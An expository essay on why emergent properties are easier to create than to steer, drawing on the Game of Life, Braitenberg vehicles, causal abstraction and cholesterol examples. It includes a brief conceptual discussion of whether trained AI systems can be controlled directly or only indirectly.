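# Creating and controlling emergent properties: why making a complex system differs from steering it

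## What does it mean to create, to control and to partly control an emergent property?

An emergent property is a property of a whole system that none of its parts has alone and that arises from how the parts interact. For example, a whirlpool forms behind a rock in a stream because water pushes on water as the current passes the rock, but no single water molecule is a whirlpool. Traffic jams, market crashes and the flocking of birds are also emergent, and many people would add intelligence, since no single nerve cell is intelligent.

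Emergent properties can be easy to create but hard to control. Anyone can make a whirlpool by dropping a rock into a stream, but few people could keep it 3 cm wide, because its size depends on the shape of the rock and the speed and depth of the water. Some writers see the same gap between creating and controlling in artificial intelligence, where developers train a system rather than write its abilities by hand.

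A complex system here means one with many parts whose interactions largely determine what the whole does. Its state is the list of values of all its variables at one moment. For the stream, that is roughly the position and velocity of every bit of water. This list is too long to work with, so people use macro variables, which summarise many parts in one number, such as temperature, traffic flow or the diameter of a whirlpool. A macro variable leaves out information, so a vast number of different states share the same value of it. For example, countless arrangements of moving water make a whirlpool 3 cm across.

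The definition of an emergent property needs its clause about interactions, because without it nearly everything qualifies. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) that even filing cabinets and decks of cards have properties that none of their parts has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* credits William Wimsatt with one test, which is whether the property survives when the parts are rearranged, swapped for others, or taken apart and put back together. The weight of a heap of stones survives all of these changes, so it is not emergent by this test, whereas a whirlpool is because it does not survive them.

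*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) uses "control" as engineers do, to mean choosing inputs to a system so that its output follows a desired path or reaches a desired end. Engineers often do this with feedback, measuring the output and adjusting the input according to the error. The governor on James Watt's steam engine worked this way. When the engine ran too fast, spinning weights swung outward and moved a valve that slowed it down; when it ran too slowly, the weights fell back.

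Three contrasts recur throughout the subject, one of which is between controlling a system's creation and controlling its behaviour. Controlling creation means choosing the parts, rules, starting conditions or training from which the system arises. Controlling behaviour means acting on an existing system so that it behaves in a chosen way. Someone who drops the rock is controlling creation, while someone who tries to narrow the whirlpool once it is spinning is trying to control behaviour.

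Total control is the ability to bring every variable of a system to any chosen value. In the standard mathematical version, given by Li and Liu (2020) in *Controlling network dynamics*, a system is controllable if inputs can steer it from any initial state to any final state in finite time. Partial control is the ability to bring one chosen property to a chosen value, whatever the rest of the system does. Network researchers study a form of it called "target control", in which they consider only the states of chosen parts of a network, as in *Energy cost for target control of complex networks* (2019). A whirlpool's diameter is a slightly different target, because it isn't a property of any single part.

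Finally, control can be direct or indirect. An engineer who fits a speed limiter to a lorry controls its top speed directly, through a known intervention. A government that fines speeding drivers influences its speed indirectly, through an incentive, and a road builder who adds bends does so through an outside limit.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers use "emergence" for two ideas with very different implications for control, which Chalmers (2006) distinguishes in *Strong and weak emergence*. In his 2002 workshop text, he calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the lower-level principles, though someone with enough patience could deduce it from them.

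Whether a property is "unexpected" depends on the observer. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) offers a stricter definition that does not depend on the observer. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rules step by step. On this account, the need to simulate does not come from human ignorance, because even someone who could calculate at unlimited speed would have to run the same steps.

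Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway devised. Each cell is alive or dead, and only two rules govern how it changes. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. One pattern of five living cells, the "glider", repeats its shape every four steps and moves one cell diagonally each time, so anybody who has watched a single cycle can say where an undisturbed glider will be a million steps later. Another pattern of five cells, the "R pentomino", grows irregularly instead. After 100 steps it has become five stable blocks, a blinking figure, a glider and some unstable clusters; after 150 steps there are three blocks and two gliders, and it is still growing. Bedau says that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out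 whether it grows for ever is to run it and watch.

Both patterns are equally easy to create, since each takes five cells, but they differ in how well a person can foresee what they will do. Weak emergence does not rule out control. Some Life patterns emit gliders and others destroy them, and Conway proved that people can arrange clusters of these patterns into logic gates, and the gates into a machine that computes anything a computer can. The machine's behaviour follows from the same birth-and-death rule as the R pentomino's mess.

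In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Nora Berenstain argues that the need to simulate is not sufficient for weak emergence, and that the large-scale states must also be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list of the parts captures them. Plain noise may be impossible to predict without running the process that makes it, but it has no pattern to summarise. This requirement matters for steering because a compressible pattern gives a controller something to aim at, such as a diameter.

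Strong emergence is far more contentious. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau finds the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that its defenders keep citing the same few papers, which were about twenty-five years old when he wrote. This dispute is mostly irrelevant to control, because whirlpools, jams and ecosystems are weakly emergent if they are emergent at all. Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, argues the same about a trained neural network's ability to predict, since no single artificial neuron has this ability but the arithmetic passing from layer to layer completely determines it. Even a strongly emergent property may still be controllable. Chalmers holds that states of consciousness vary systematically with states of the brain, and anaesthetists rely on regularities of that kind every day without having deduced consciousness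 from physics.

### Does "emergent" explain anything?

Some critics think the word "emergent" does harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, complained in *The Futility of Emergence* that people say "intelligence is an emergent phenomenon" as if this explained intelligence, even though it lets them make no new predictions. He suggests deleting "emergent" from the sentence, or replacing it with "magical", to see whether anything is lost. He accepts the verb in a claim such as "chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms", because there it refers to a specific model, quantum electrodynamics, which can be judged on its merits.

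The LessWrong user DragonGod argues in *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* that calling a property emergent doesn't explain it but does give some information about it, much like calling an algorithm recursive. Nobody could write the sorting program quicksort knowing only that it is recursive, but knowing this narrows the search. Likewise, to call a property emergent is to claim that it depends on how the parts interact and that no part has it to any degree. Finding a part that has the property would refute the claim. One commenter objected that by this definition a brain's having a mass above one kilogram is also emergent, though that fact plays no role in any interesting theory of brains.

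Yudkowsky seems right that the word "emergence" explains nothing, but DragonGod also seems right that it classifies something, and the classification has some practical use. If a property depends on interactions, improving the parts one at a time may not improve the whole. A commenter in the same thread gave the example of building a computer, where a better processor doesn't help if it doesn't fit the socket on the motherboard. But a person who wants to steer an emergent property needs either the specific model that Yudkowsky asks for or a method that works without one.

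### The argument of *Emergence and Control*

*Emergence and Control* (meanderingmoose, 2020), a short essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that steering requires an extensive model and draws a conclusion about AI from this. The essay starts with the whirlpool and makes five main claims.

1. Creation needs only the right starting conditions. To get a whirlpool a person supplies running water and an obstacle, and the laws of physics do the rest. To get intelligence, developers will need a suitable initial arrangement of artificial neurons and a rule for updating the connections, but no full account of how the finished system works.

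2. Steering needs a model of how the property arises. The rock's size and shape and the water's speed and depth affect the whirlpool together and in complicated ways, so someone who wants a particular behaviour must work out mathematically which arrangement produces it.

3. Partial control needs the same complete model as total control. All aspects of the whirlpool's behaviour are interconnected, so a person who cares only about a 3 cm diameter must still model everything. meanderingmoose grants that the partial goal has more solutions, since more arrangements of rock and water will satisfy it.

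4. Outside constraints are inexact. One can put barriers in the water behind the rock, but their effect on the whirlpool will be rough unless one builds a complete model that includes the barriers.

5. People can therefore govern intelligence only indirectly, by reward and punishment, much as law governs human beings. Developers will not know how a system represents an idea such as harm, and the representation will keep changing as the system learns, so an instruction like "do no harm to humans" has nothing fixed to attach to.

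The last claim does not follow from the whirlpool example alone, because it also assumes that a learning system revises its own concepts. Meanderingmoose calls this the "fluidity" of intelligence. A whirlpool, by contrast, obeys the same physics from one day to the next.

The essay's example from machine learning is a program that recognises cats. The programmer chooses the layers of artificial neurons and supplies thousands of labelled pictures, and training adjusts the connections until the program labels the pictures correctly. The programmer never has to think about whiskers or fur. This also means, meanderingmoose argues, that the programmer cannot edit the finished system to ignore one type of cat, because nobody knows where or how it represents that type. The programmer could relabel all pictures of those cats as "not a cat" and train on them. meanderingmoose counts this as an external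 method. In the vocabulary set out above it is control of creation, because it changes the training from which the system arises. Which term we use affects how pessimistic the example looks.

### Four meanings of "hard"

When meanderingmoose writes that partial control is as hard as total control, "hard" could mean at least four things. A simple model from control theory helps to separate them. For a network whose parts influence one another in simple proportion, Li and Liu write

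$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}(t)}{dt} = \mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{x}(t) + \mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{u}(t).$$

Here **x** is the state, **A** records which part affects which and how strongly, **u** lists the outside inputs, and **B** records which parts each input acts on.

Effort is the size of the inputs. Control theorists usually measure it as an energy, by squaring the inputs, adding them up over the time the steering takes, and halving the total. In the stream, effort would be something like the power of the pumps.

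The number of inputs is the length of the list **u**, which is how many quantities somebody must be able to adjust separately. A network that needs few inputs can still be hard to control. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) found that driving a network through the smallest sufficient set of parts often takes so much energy that the desired state is out of reach in practice.

Knowledge is what the controller must find out before acting, which in this model is the contents of **A** and **B**. Liu and Barabási write that controlling a complex system generally requires an accurate map of which parts interact, a description of how they interact, and precise values for the quantities in that description. For most complex systems, at least one of these is missing. When they wrote, maps of the interactions between proteins in human cells covered less than 20% of the possible pairs.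 They also maintain that researchers can address many basic control problems without knowing every detail, so how much knowledge is required depends on the task.

Planning means computing what to do once one has the necessary knowledge. Li and Liu describe an efficient algorithm for finding the smallest set of parts that must receive inputs for the whole network to be controllable. *Functional target controllability of networks* (2019) reports that the corresponding problem for a chosen set of targets is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the network grows. Controlling part of a network can therefore take fewer inputs than controlling all of it and still be harder to plan. Bedau's simulations also belong under planning, because a player who knows the rule of Life perfectly may still have to run it to learn what a starting pattern will do.

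meanderingmoose claims that partial control is as hard as total control because both need the same complete model, which is a claim about knowledge. meanderingmoose also concedes that a partial goal has more solutions, which bears on planning because a search with more acceptable answers may end sooner. meanderingmoose makes no claim about the other two, effort and the number of inputs.

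## Why can people make systems that they cannot steer?

To make a system, a person supplies parts, rules and a starting state, then lets it run. Mathematicians call finding the result from a given starting state a forward problem. If *x* is the starting state and *F* stands for everything that happens between it and the result, the problem is to find *F*(*x*). Someone who drops a rock into a stream doesn't have to calculate *F*(*x*), because the moving water produces the result.

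To steer a system, a person has to find an *x* that produces a wanted result *y*, so that *F*(*x*) = *y*. Here *x* may include later interventions as well as the starting state. This is an inverse problem, and it can fail in ways that a forward problem cannot. There may be no *x* that gives the wanted result, or there may be many, but nobody can find one among the far larger number that don't. Running the system backwards often doesn't help either, because different starting states can lead to the same result.

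### Running Life forwards and backwards

Conway's Game of Life shows the difference between making a system and steering it clearly, because the player knows the whole rule. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell stays alive if it has two or three. Below, the left grid shows three living cells in an L shape, the middle grid shows how many living neighbours each cell has, and the right grid shows the next step.

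```
start        neighbours     next step
. . . .      1 2 2 1        . . . .
. # # .      2 2 2 1        . # # .
. # . .      2 2 3 1        . # # .
. . . .      1 1 1 0        . . . .
```

Each living cell has two living neighbours, so all three survive. The dead cell in the inside corner of the L has three, so it comes alive. The four cells form a square, which players call a block. It never changes again, because each of its cells has three living neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two.

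Now suppose someone sees only the block and asks what came before it. It could have been the L, any of the three other Ls (each missing a different corner), or the block itself. It could also have been an L with a lone living cell far away, because a lone cell dies at the next step and leaves nothing behind.

With larger targets the number of possibilities gets out of hand. Each cell's next state depends on its neighbours, so a player who wants a certain *n* × *n* pattern must choose the cells of a square two cells wider. Beer (2022), in *Cultivating the Garden of Eden*, gives the number of candidates as

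$$2^{(n+2)^2}.$$

A 7 × 7 target has 2<sup>81</sup> candidate predecessors, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, whereas computing those 49 cells forward takes 49 counts of neighbours. Since there are 2<sup>49</sup> possible targets of this size, the average target has 2<sup>32</sup> actual predecessors, or about four billion. But a random guess at a predecessor of an average target succeeds only once in 2<sup>49</sup> tries, or about 563 trillion. Going back ten steps instead of one raises the number of candidates to 2<sup>729</sup>.

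Serious searches are systematic. Beer's program works back from the target one cell at a time, lists the neighbourhoods that could have produced each cell, and backs up when two choices conflict. Other researchers translate the question into a logic problem and give it to a general-purpose solver.

### Patterns that nothing leads to

Some Life patterns have no predecessor, meaning that the rule never produces them from another pattern. Players call such a pattern a Garden of Eden because it can exist only at the beginning, when someone sets it up by hand. Roger Banks found the first in 1971, a pattern of 226 living cells in a 33 × 9 rectangle. Someone who can only choose an earlier pattern and let Life run therefore cannot have total control.

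The mathematicians Edward Moore and John Myhill had already proved that a grid system of this type has Gardens of Eden exactly when it has "twins", two different patterns with the same future. Beer explains that an empty 5 × 5 square and a 5 × 5 square with one living cell in the middle are twins in Life, because the lone cell dies without affecting anything.

A count leads from twins to Gardens of Eden. Divide a large starting square into *m*² blocks of 5 × 5 cells, with a border one cell wide around the whole, which adds 20*m* + 4 cells. A block with a lone central cell does the same as an empty block, so each block has at most 2<sup>25</sup> − 1 fillings that make any difference. The starting square can therefore lead to at most

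$$(2^{25}-1)^{m^2}\times 2^{20m+4}$$

different results, while the number of conceivable targets is 2 to the power 25*m*². Once *m* is large enough there are more targets than results, because the loss from twins grows with the area of the square and the border grows only with its width. Some targets must then have no predecessor.

This count guarantees a Garden of Eden only in squares more than two billion cells wide, but searchers have found them in 10 × 10 squares. None exist in squares 6 × 6 or smaller. Beer ruled out 7 × 7 after several years of computing, and the 8 × 8 and 9 × 9 cases were still open in 2022.

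Salo and Törmä (2023) proved in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* that deciding whether a finite pattern has a predecessor is NP-complete. The problem is therefore NP-hard, like planning for chosen targets in a network, but anyone can check a proposed predecessor quickly by running it forward one step.

The proof uses logic circuits made of Life patterns. A line of living cells two cells thick serves as a wire. Its signal is a stripe in the predecessor that repeats every three cells, and the stripe's position stands for 0 or 1. Other patterns serve as gates. The whole pattern has a predecessor exactly when some choice of 0s and 1s satisfies the circuit, and finding such a choice is a standard NP-complete problem.

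For infinite patterns that repeat in both directions, Salo and Törmä proved that no program can give the right answer every time. Rice's theorem similarly rules out a general method for checking what computer programs do. Salo and Törmä used solver programs to check their gates, and could confirm only the most obvious cases by simpler means.

These theorems are about the hardest cases. How much harder an inverse problem is than the forward one depends on the target and the system. Finding a predecessor of the block took a moment, and a player who wants a glider at a certain place a million steps from now can start one 250,000 cells back along its diagonal. Salo and Törmä note that one-step questions, such as whether a pattern has a predecessor, are much easier in one-dimensional automata, whose cells form a single row. There, a program can work out directly from the rule which patterns have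 no predecessor.

### Uphill analysis and downhill invention

Another inverse problem is to work back from a system's behaviour to the mechanism inside it. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg explored this in his 1984 book *Vehicles* with a series of imaginary toy machines. His vehicle 2a has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, with each sensor wired to the motor on its own side. More light on a sensor makes its motor turn faster. The robotics text *Braitenberg Vehicles* explains that if a lamp stands ahead and to the right, the right motor turns faster and the vehicle veers left, away from the lamp. If the builder crosses the wires, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and hits it at speed, and Braitenberg joked that people would call this vehicle aggressive and vehicle 2a a coward.

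It is easy to work out this behaviour from the wiring, but an observer who sees only the behaviour has to guess at the wiring. Braitenberg called this the law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention". His explanation, quoted by Chialvo (2008) in *Emergent complexity*, is that a builder follows a straight path from mechanism to behaviour, while an analyst has to search for the way. Braitenberg added that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity. In *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, a review of Braitenberg's book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi finds some hope in this, since natural mechanisms such as brains may be less complicated than they look.

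Braitenberg's law is about understanding, but steering doesn't always require it. A child with a torch could discover within a minute that vehicle 2a turns away from light, and then drive it around a room without knowing that it has wires. The law also assumes that the inventor chose the mechanism. Developers don't choose the mechanism that a neural network learns in training, so they have to analyse it much as an outsider would.

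### Computational irreducibility

Even a builder who knows the whole mechanism may be unable to predict what it will do. In some of Braitenberg's later vehicles, increasing light speeds up a motor to a point, then slows it down. He warned readers that they would struggle to imagine the variety of behaviour that results.

The need to simulate that Bedau describes is close to what the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. Wolfram writes in *A New Kind of Science* that predicting an irreducible system takes almost as many steps as the system itself goes through. He contrasts this with an idealised planet, whose position at any date can be calculated from a formula. People had to run the R pentomino to learn that it settles down after 1,103 steps with 116 living cells.

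Wolfram thinks that most systems with complex behaviour are computationally irreducible, but Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) call this a conjecture in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. They also found a fault in the simple definition, under which a system is irreducible if nobody can find state *n* without computing every earlier state. Someone could compute slightly different states and correct only the last one, which would avoid the system's real states without saving any work. Zwirn and Delahaye's own definition allows for such detours, and they prove that no computation can be faster than simulating a system that meets it.

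Irreducibility makes inverse problems take more computation, because anyone searching by trial and error has to run every trial to the end. But an inverse problem can be hard even when the system is easy to predict. In the Game of Life, for example, working back one step is NP-complete, although computing the next step is trivial.

Irreducibility also means that a forecast cannot skip steps, but a fast computer can still forecast a slow system by simulating each step more quickly than the system takes it. Feedback may not need a long forecast. A thermostat, which works on the same principle as Watt's governor, keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting the weather. A player of Life who may delete cells between steps can use the same approach to keep a growing R pentomino below 100 living cells. She counts the cells after each step and removes any surplus, without knowing whether the pattern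 would ever have stopped growing by itself.

Feedback works only if the controller can measure the property, knows which way an input will move it, and acts before the error becomes too large to correct. A player who can choose only the starting pattern has no feedback, so irreducibility is a serious obstacle for her.

### Predicting patterns but not particulars

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in a 1964 essay on complex phenomena that science can often predict what kind of pattern a complex system will form but not the particular events within it. He thought that even with a correct theory of markets, for instance, nobody could collect all the facts that determine the outcome. Wolfram's irreducibility is a different obstacle, because it limits planning even when knowledge is complete.

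Chialvo describes experiments in which ants reach a fork in a bridge. Each ant leaves scent as it walks and tends to follow the scent of others, so most ants eventually use the same branch. If the branches are alike, an observer can predict that this will happen but not which branch the ants will use.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, found a precise version of pattern prediction in one-dimensional automata. They replaced groups of cells with summaries, which physicists call coarse-graining, and looked for a new rule that the summaries obey. If *f* is the original rule, *P* turns a row of cells *x* into its summary, and *g* is the new rule, then the requirement is

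$$P\big(f^{T}(x)\big) = g\big(P(x)\big).$$

Running the original system for *T* steps and then summarising it must give the same answer as summarising it first and applying the new rule once. Israeli and Goldenfeld found rules of this kind even for irreducible automata. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) gives the example of rule 110, an automaton that they reduced to a much simpler and predictable system.

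A system can be predictable in summary even when its details are unpredictable. This helps a controller only if the summary includes the property they care about. For example, a law for the average speed of a stream may not help predict the width of a whirlpool in it.

In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek advised policymakers to act like gardeners, who provide the conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen, who shape each piece. This advice seems too cautious for some systems. Chialvo reports that model ants amplify weak traces of scent. This makes it hard to predict which branch they will choose, but it also means that a person could probably make them choose the left branch by putting a little scent on it early on.

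### Is creation the first step of control?

meanderingmoose calls the ability to create an instance of something "the first step" in controlling it. Yet people rode horses for thousands of years without being able to build one, and engineers divert rivers that they could never have made. A rider needs reins, a sense of where the horse is going and some experience of how it responds. None of these depends on knowing how to assemble a horse.

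People can also make a system without being able to steer it, so the two abilities are separate. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of feedback, pointed out that a designer can make a game-playing program that learns to beat its designer. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* recounts that the designer has to supply only the legal moves, a clear way of scoring them, and a way for the program to adjust its play to score higher. The designer doesn't have to know the winning moves, and so may be unable to predict what the program will do next.

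meanderingmoose's view still has some merit. Someone who can make many whirlpools can experiment on them and learn which rocks give which widths. The horse is also an unusually easy case for steering, because it keeps its own balance and chooses its own footing, and because breeders and trainers have done much of the work before the rider mounts. Breeders control the creation of horses by choosing which ones become parents, without having to build a horse from parts.

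### Making one to specification

In meanderingmoose's example, creating a whirlpool is easy because the maker will accept any whirlpool, and nearly any rock in a brisk stream will make one. Creating one to a specification, such as a width of 3 cm, is not easy, because the maker has to work back from the width to the rock. This is an inverse problem, and the maker faces it before there is any whirlpool to steer.

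Making a complex system differs from steering it in how many starting states give an acceptable result. If a fraction *p* of all possible starting states does, random trials take 1/*p* attempts on average. When any whirlpool is acceptable, *p* is close to one, but when the goal is a specific 7 × 7 pattern one step ahead in the Game of Life, *p* averages one in 563 trillion.

When a system has few settings, people can solve the inverse problem by running the forward problem many times. Chialvo describes a computer model in which two numbers set how strongly ants respond to scent. The researchers tried 48 combinations and ran each for 5,000 steps. With weak responses the ants wandered at random, and with very strong ones they clumped together and stopped. Trails formed at intermediate strengths. Anyone who wants trails can choose suitable settings from these results, but the results don't show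 how to put a trail in a chosen place. The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of settings. Testing every combination of ten settings with seven values each would take more than 280 million runs.

Some software engineers hope to build useful systems in this way on purpose. Rousis (2016), in *Disciplined Exploitation of Emergent Properties*, proposed an experimental framework for designers who choose simple local rules to produce a wanted behaviour in the whole system. The framework builds on an earlier system whose rules imitate biology, and a second, independent implementation reproduced many of the original findings. This is evidence that the same rules can reproduce the same emergent behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that a designer could find rules to meet an arbitrary specification.

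A designer can also avoid much of the search by limiting how the parts interact. People who build computers inside Life place patterns they already understand far enough apart that the patterns affect one another only through gliders, so they do not have to search all possible grids for one that calculates. They can do this because they choose the layout, whereas someone steering an existing stream has to deal with whatever interactions it already has.

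## Can an emergent property be set directly, or only through its parts?

Nobody can widen a whirlpool without changing how some of its water moves. Philosophers say the width "supervenes" on the state of the water, meaning that two whirlpools whose water is in exactly the same state must have the same width. But water in many different states can form whirlpools of the same width.

Strictly speaking, people can only set an emergent property through its parts. Someone who warms a room to 20 degrees does it through the molecules, but she doesn't have to think about any of them. In practice, what matters is how much a person must decide about the parts to get the effects she wants from the whole.

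### Fat-handed interventions

Supervenience poses a problem for interventionism, an account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward developed in a 2003 book. On this account, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X and leave Y's other causes alone. For example, pushing a barometer's needle with a finger leaves the air pressure unchanged and no storm follows, so the needle doesn't cause storms.

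A researcher cannot change a whirlpool's width without also changing how the water moves, and that movement has effects of its own. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed". *Fat-handed Interventions, Downward Causation and the Limits of Interventionism* (Fazzini, 2025) describes the same problem for the mind, where any intervention on a mental property also changes the underlying physical state.

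Baumgartner argues in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* that if Woodward's account is correct, a property that supervenes on the parts cannot influence anything that the parts bring about. Any effect we attribute to the whirlpool's width would then be caused by the water instead.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments are wrong about what a researcher should hold fixed. It makes sense to hold the air pressure fixed while moving the needle, because either could change without the other, but not to hold the water fixed while widening the whirlpool. Woodward's revised account therefore allows an intervention on a property to also change whatever that property supervenes on. Baumgartner objects that this weaker version either doesn't apply to a macro property's effects on the parts or makes claims about such effects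 meaningless. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses fat-handed interventions to explain why whole and parts change together without either causing the other.

This dispute matters less for control than it seems to. Both sides agree that a heater changes a room's temperature and the motion of its molecules together, but they disagree about which of the two causes the effects that follow. The person at the thermostat instead needs to know whether those effects depend on which of the many possible molecular changes came with the new temperature.

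### Total cholesterol

How the parts produce the whole sometimes matters a great deal. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) treat total cholesterol as a combination of two types, LDL and HDL. In their example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. The numbers below are invented, and the biology is simplified.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
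|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

Suppose a doctor wants to bring a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The patient's risk is 10% if she does this with high HDL and low LDL, but 80% if she does it with low HDL and high LDL. Spirtes and Scheines also suppose that 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, which gives a risk of about 48% in the whole population. The doctor can therefore reach her target and still either greatly lower or greatly raise the patient's risk. Spirtes and Scheines call this kind of manipulation ambiguous.

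She would not see this problem in ordinary data. With these numbers, 12% of people have a medium total because of HDL and 32% because of LDL, so about 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease. This figure is correct for the population, but neither treatment would produce it. A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem either. If every patient takes the same drug, the trial measures the effect of that drug's mix of HDL and LDL, and the results don't show that another drug might reach the same total and have the opposite effect.

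*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar case from real research. Some diet trials found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, while others found the opposite.

Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. A medium total now gives a 30% risk, whichever type of cholesterol is high, so the doctor can ignore the mix when considering heart disease. But the example includes a second disease, whose risk is 90% when HDL is high and 20% when it is low, and a medium total still doesn't determine that risk. Whether someone can set a property directly depends on which of its effects she cares about. The width of a whirlpool might determine whether it fits between two rocks but not whether it drags down a leaf, because whirlpools of the same width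 can spin at different speeds.

### Temperature

A room's temperature is much easier to set than total cholesterol because nearly every arrangement of molecules at 20°C has the same large-scale effects. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) argues that the exact state of the molecules is a poor answer to what causes a thermostat to read 20°C, since many other states would have given the same reading. The temperature is a better answer because a different temperature would have changed the reading.

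It is easy to warm a glass of water but almost impossible to change the momentum of one chosen molecule in it, as Rosas, Geiger and colleagues point out in *Software in the natural world* (2024). When a gas is heated, it hardly matters whether the heat comes from a radiator, an oven or sunlight, because the molecules (about 10<sup>22</sup> in a litre) collide constantly and unusual arrangements soon turn into ordinary ones.

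Even temperature can't always be described by one number. If the hot air in a room has gathered under the ceiling, the average may be 20 degrees while a person on the floor is cold. A fan fixes this by mixing the air, so that one number is enough to describe the room again.

### Two routes to the same result

The difference between cholesterol and temperature has a precise form in the study of causal abstraction, which asks when a simple causal model is faithful to a detailed one. The test resembles the one that Israeli and Goldenfeld applied to coarse-grained automata, but it concerns interventions. Intervening on the parts and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising the intervention first and applying it to a model that contains only macro variables. Rubenstein and colleagues write this condition, in slightly different notation, as

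$$\tau\big(P^{\,\mathrm{do}(i)}\big)=Q^{\,\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}\qquad\text{for every allowed intervention } i.$$

Here *i* is an intervention on the parts, and *P* with do(*i*) gives the probability of each outcome in the detailed model after that intervention. The function *τ* turns a detailed outcome into its summary. On the right, *ω*(*i*) is the matching intervention on the macro variables, and *Q* gives the probabilities in the simple model.

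Total cholesterol fails this test if the simple model includes only total cholesterol and heart disease. "High HDL, low LDL" and "low HDL, high LDL" both become "medium total", so the right side of the equation is the same for both. But the left side is a 10% risk for one and an 80% risk for the other, so the equation can't hold in both cases.

Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that averages pass the test in some linear systems. Imagine three taps that feed two tanks through a tangle of pipes. If no pipe leaks, every litre from any tap ends up in one of the tanks, so when the taps supply 2 litres each on average, the tanks receive 3 litres each on average. It doesn't matter which taps the water came from. In general, for *n* causes and *m* effects, the rule is

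$$\text{average effect}=\frac{a\,n}{m}\times\text{average cause}+\text{noise},$$

where *a* is the total effect of one unit of any cause, which is 1 litre per litre here. The rule requires *a* to be the same for every cause. If one tap loses half its water through a leak, 6 litres from that tap give the tanks an average of only 1.5 litres, while 6 litres from the others still give 3. The average flow is then an ambiguous target, just as total cholesterol is when one type harms and the other protects.

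Whether a macro variable can be set directly also depends on which interventions are possible. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes 99 voters in three groups of 33, where everyone in a group responds to two advertisements in the same way. If a campaign can only run advertisements, it can work with the three group totals and ignore individual voters. The totals are no longer enough if it can also change one particular person's vote, because that act doesn't correspond to any definite intervention on them. Likewise, an intervention on total cholesterol would be unambiguous if doctors had only one drug and it always produced the same mix of cholesterol types.

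Beckers and Halpern think Rubenstein and colleagues' condition is too easy to satisfy. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, conveniently chosen probabilities can make two unrelated models each count as a faithful summary of the other. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the match to hold for all probabilities of the background conditions, and they let the summary determine which interventions in the two models correspond. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) avoids part of this problem in another framework by requiring consistency regardless of the probabilities.

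Even when a summary passes a strict test, its macro variables may not be separately adjustable. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, one variable counts the black pixels in the upper half of a 100 × 100 grid, and another counts those in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so blackening the whole upper half makes the left-half count at least 2,500. This side effect comes from the variables' definitions, so a better tool would not remove it.

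Researchers also use causal abstraction to interpret neural networks, as *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) describes. One attempt to intervene on a trait is activation steering, which adds a vector to a language model's internal activations.

### Does the macro variable govern its own future?

A person who steers a system usually cares where a macro variable goes after she sets it. If that depends on the details of the parts, she may set the variable correctly and later find it somewhere unexpected. A macro variable is dynamically closed when its own past predicts its future as well as full knowledge of the parts would. Rosas and colleagues compare this to software. When a computer runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors, so a programmer can ignore the electrons.

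Imagine a cat in a flat where the door between the kitchen and the bedroom is shut. Each room has a red chair and a blue chair. Every minute the cat picks one of the two chairs in its room at random, possibly the one it is already on. The table gives the chance of each move.

| From / to | Kitchen red | Kitchen blue | Bedroom red | Bedroom blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen red | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
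| Kitchen blue | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom red | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Bedroom blue | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The cat's room is a closed macro variable because knowing which chair the cat is on doesn't help predict which room it will be in. Anyone who wants the cat in the kitchen for the next hour can put it on either kitchen chair. Whether the cat is on the red kitchen chair isn't a closed variable. If someone moves the cat from that chair to the blue kitchen chair, it may be back a minute later, but it won't be if she moves it to the bedroom.

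Rosas and colleagues express this kind of closure as an equation between two amounts of information:

$$I(Z_{\text{past}};Z_{\text{future}})=I(X_{\text{past}};Z_{\text{future}}).$$

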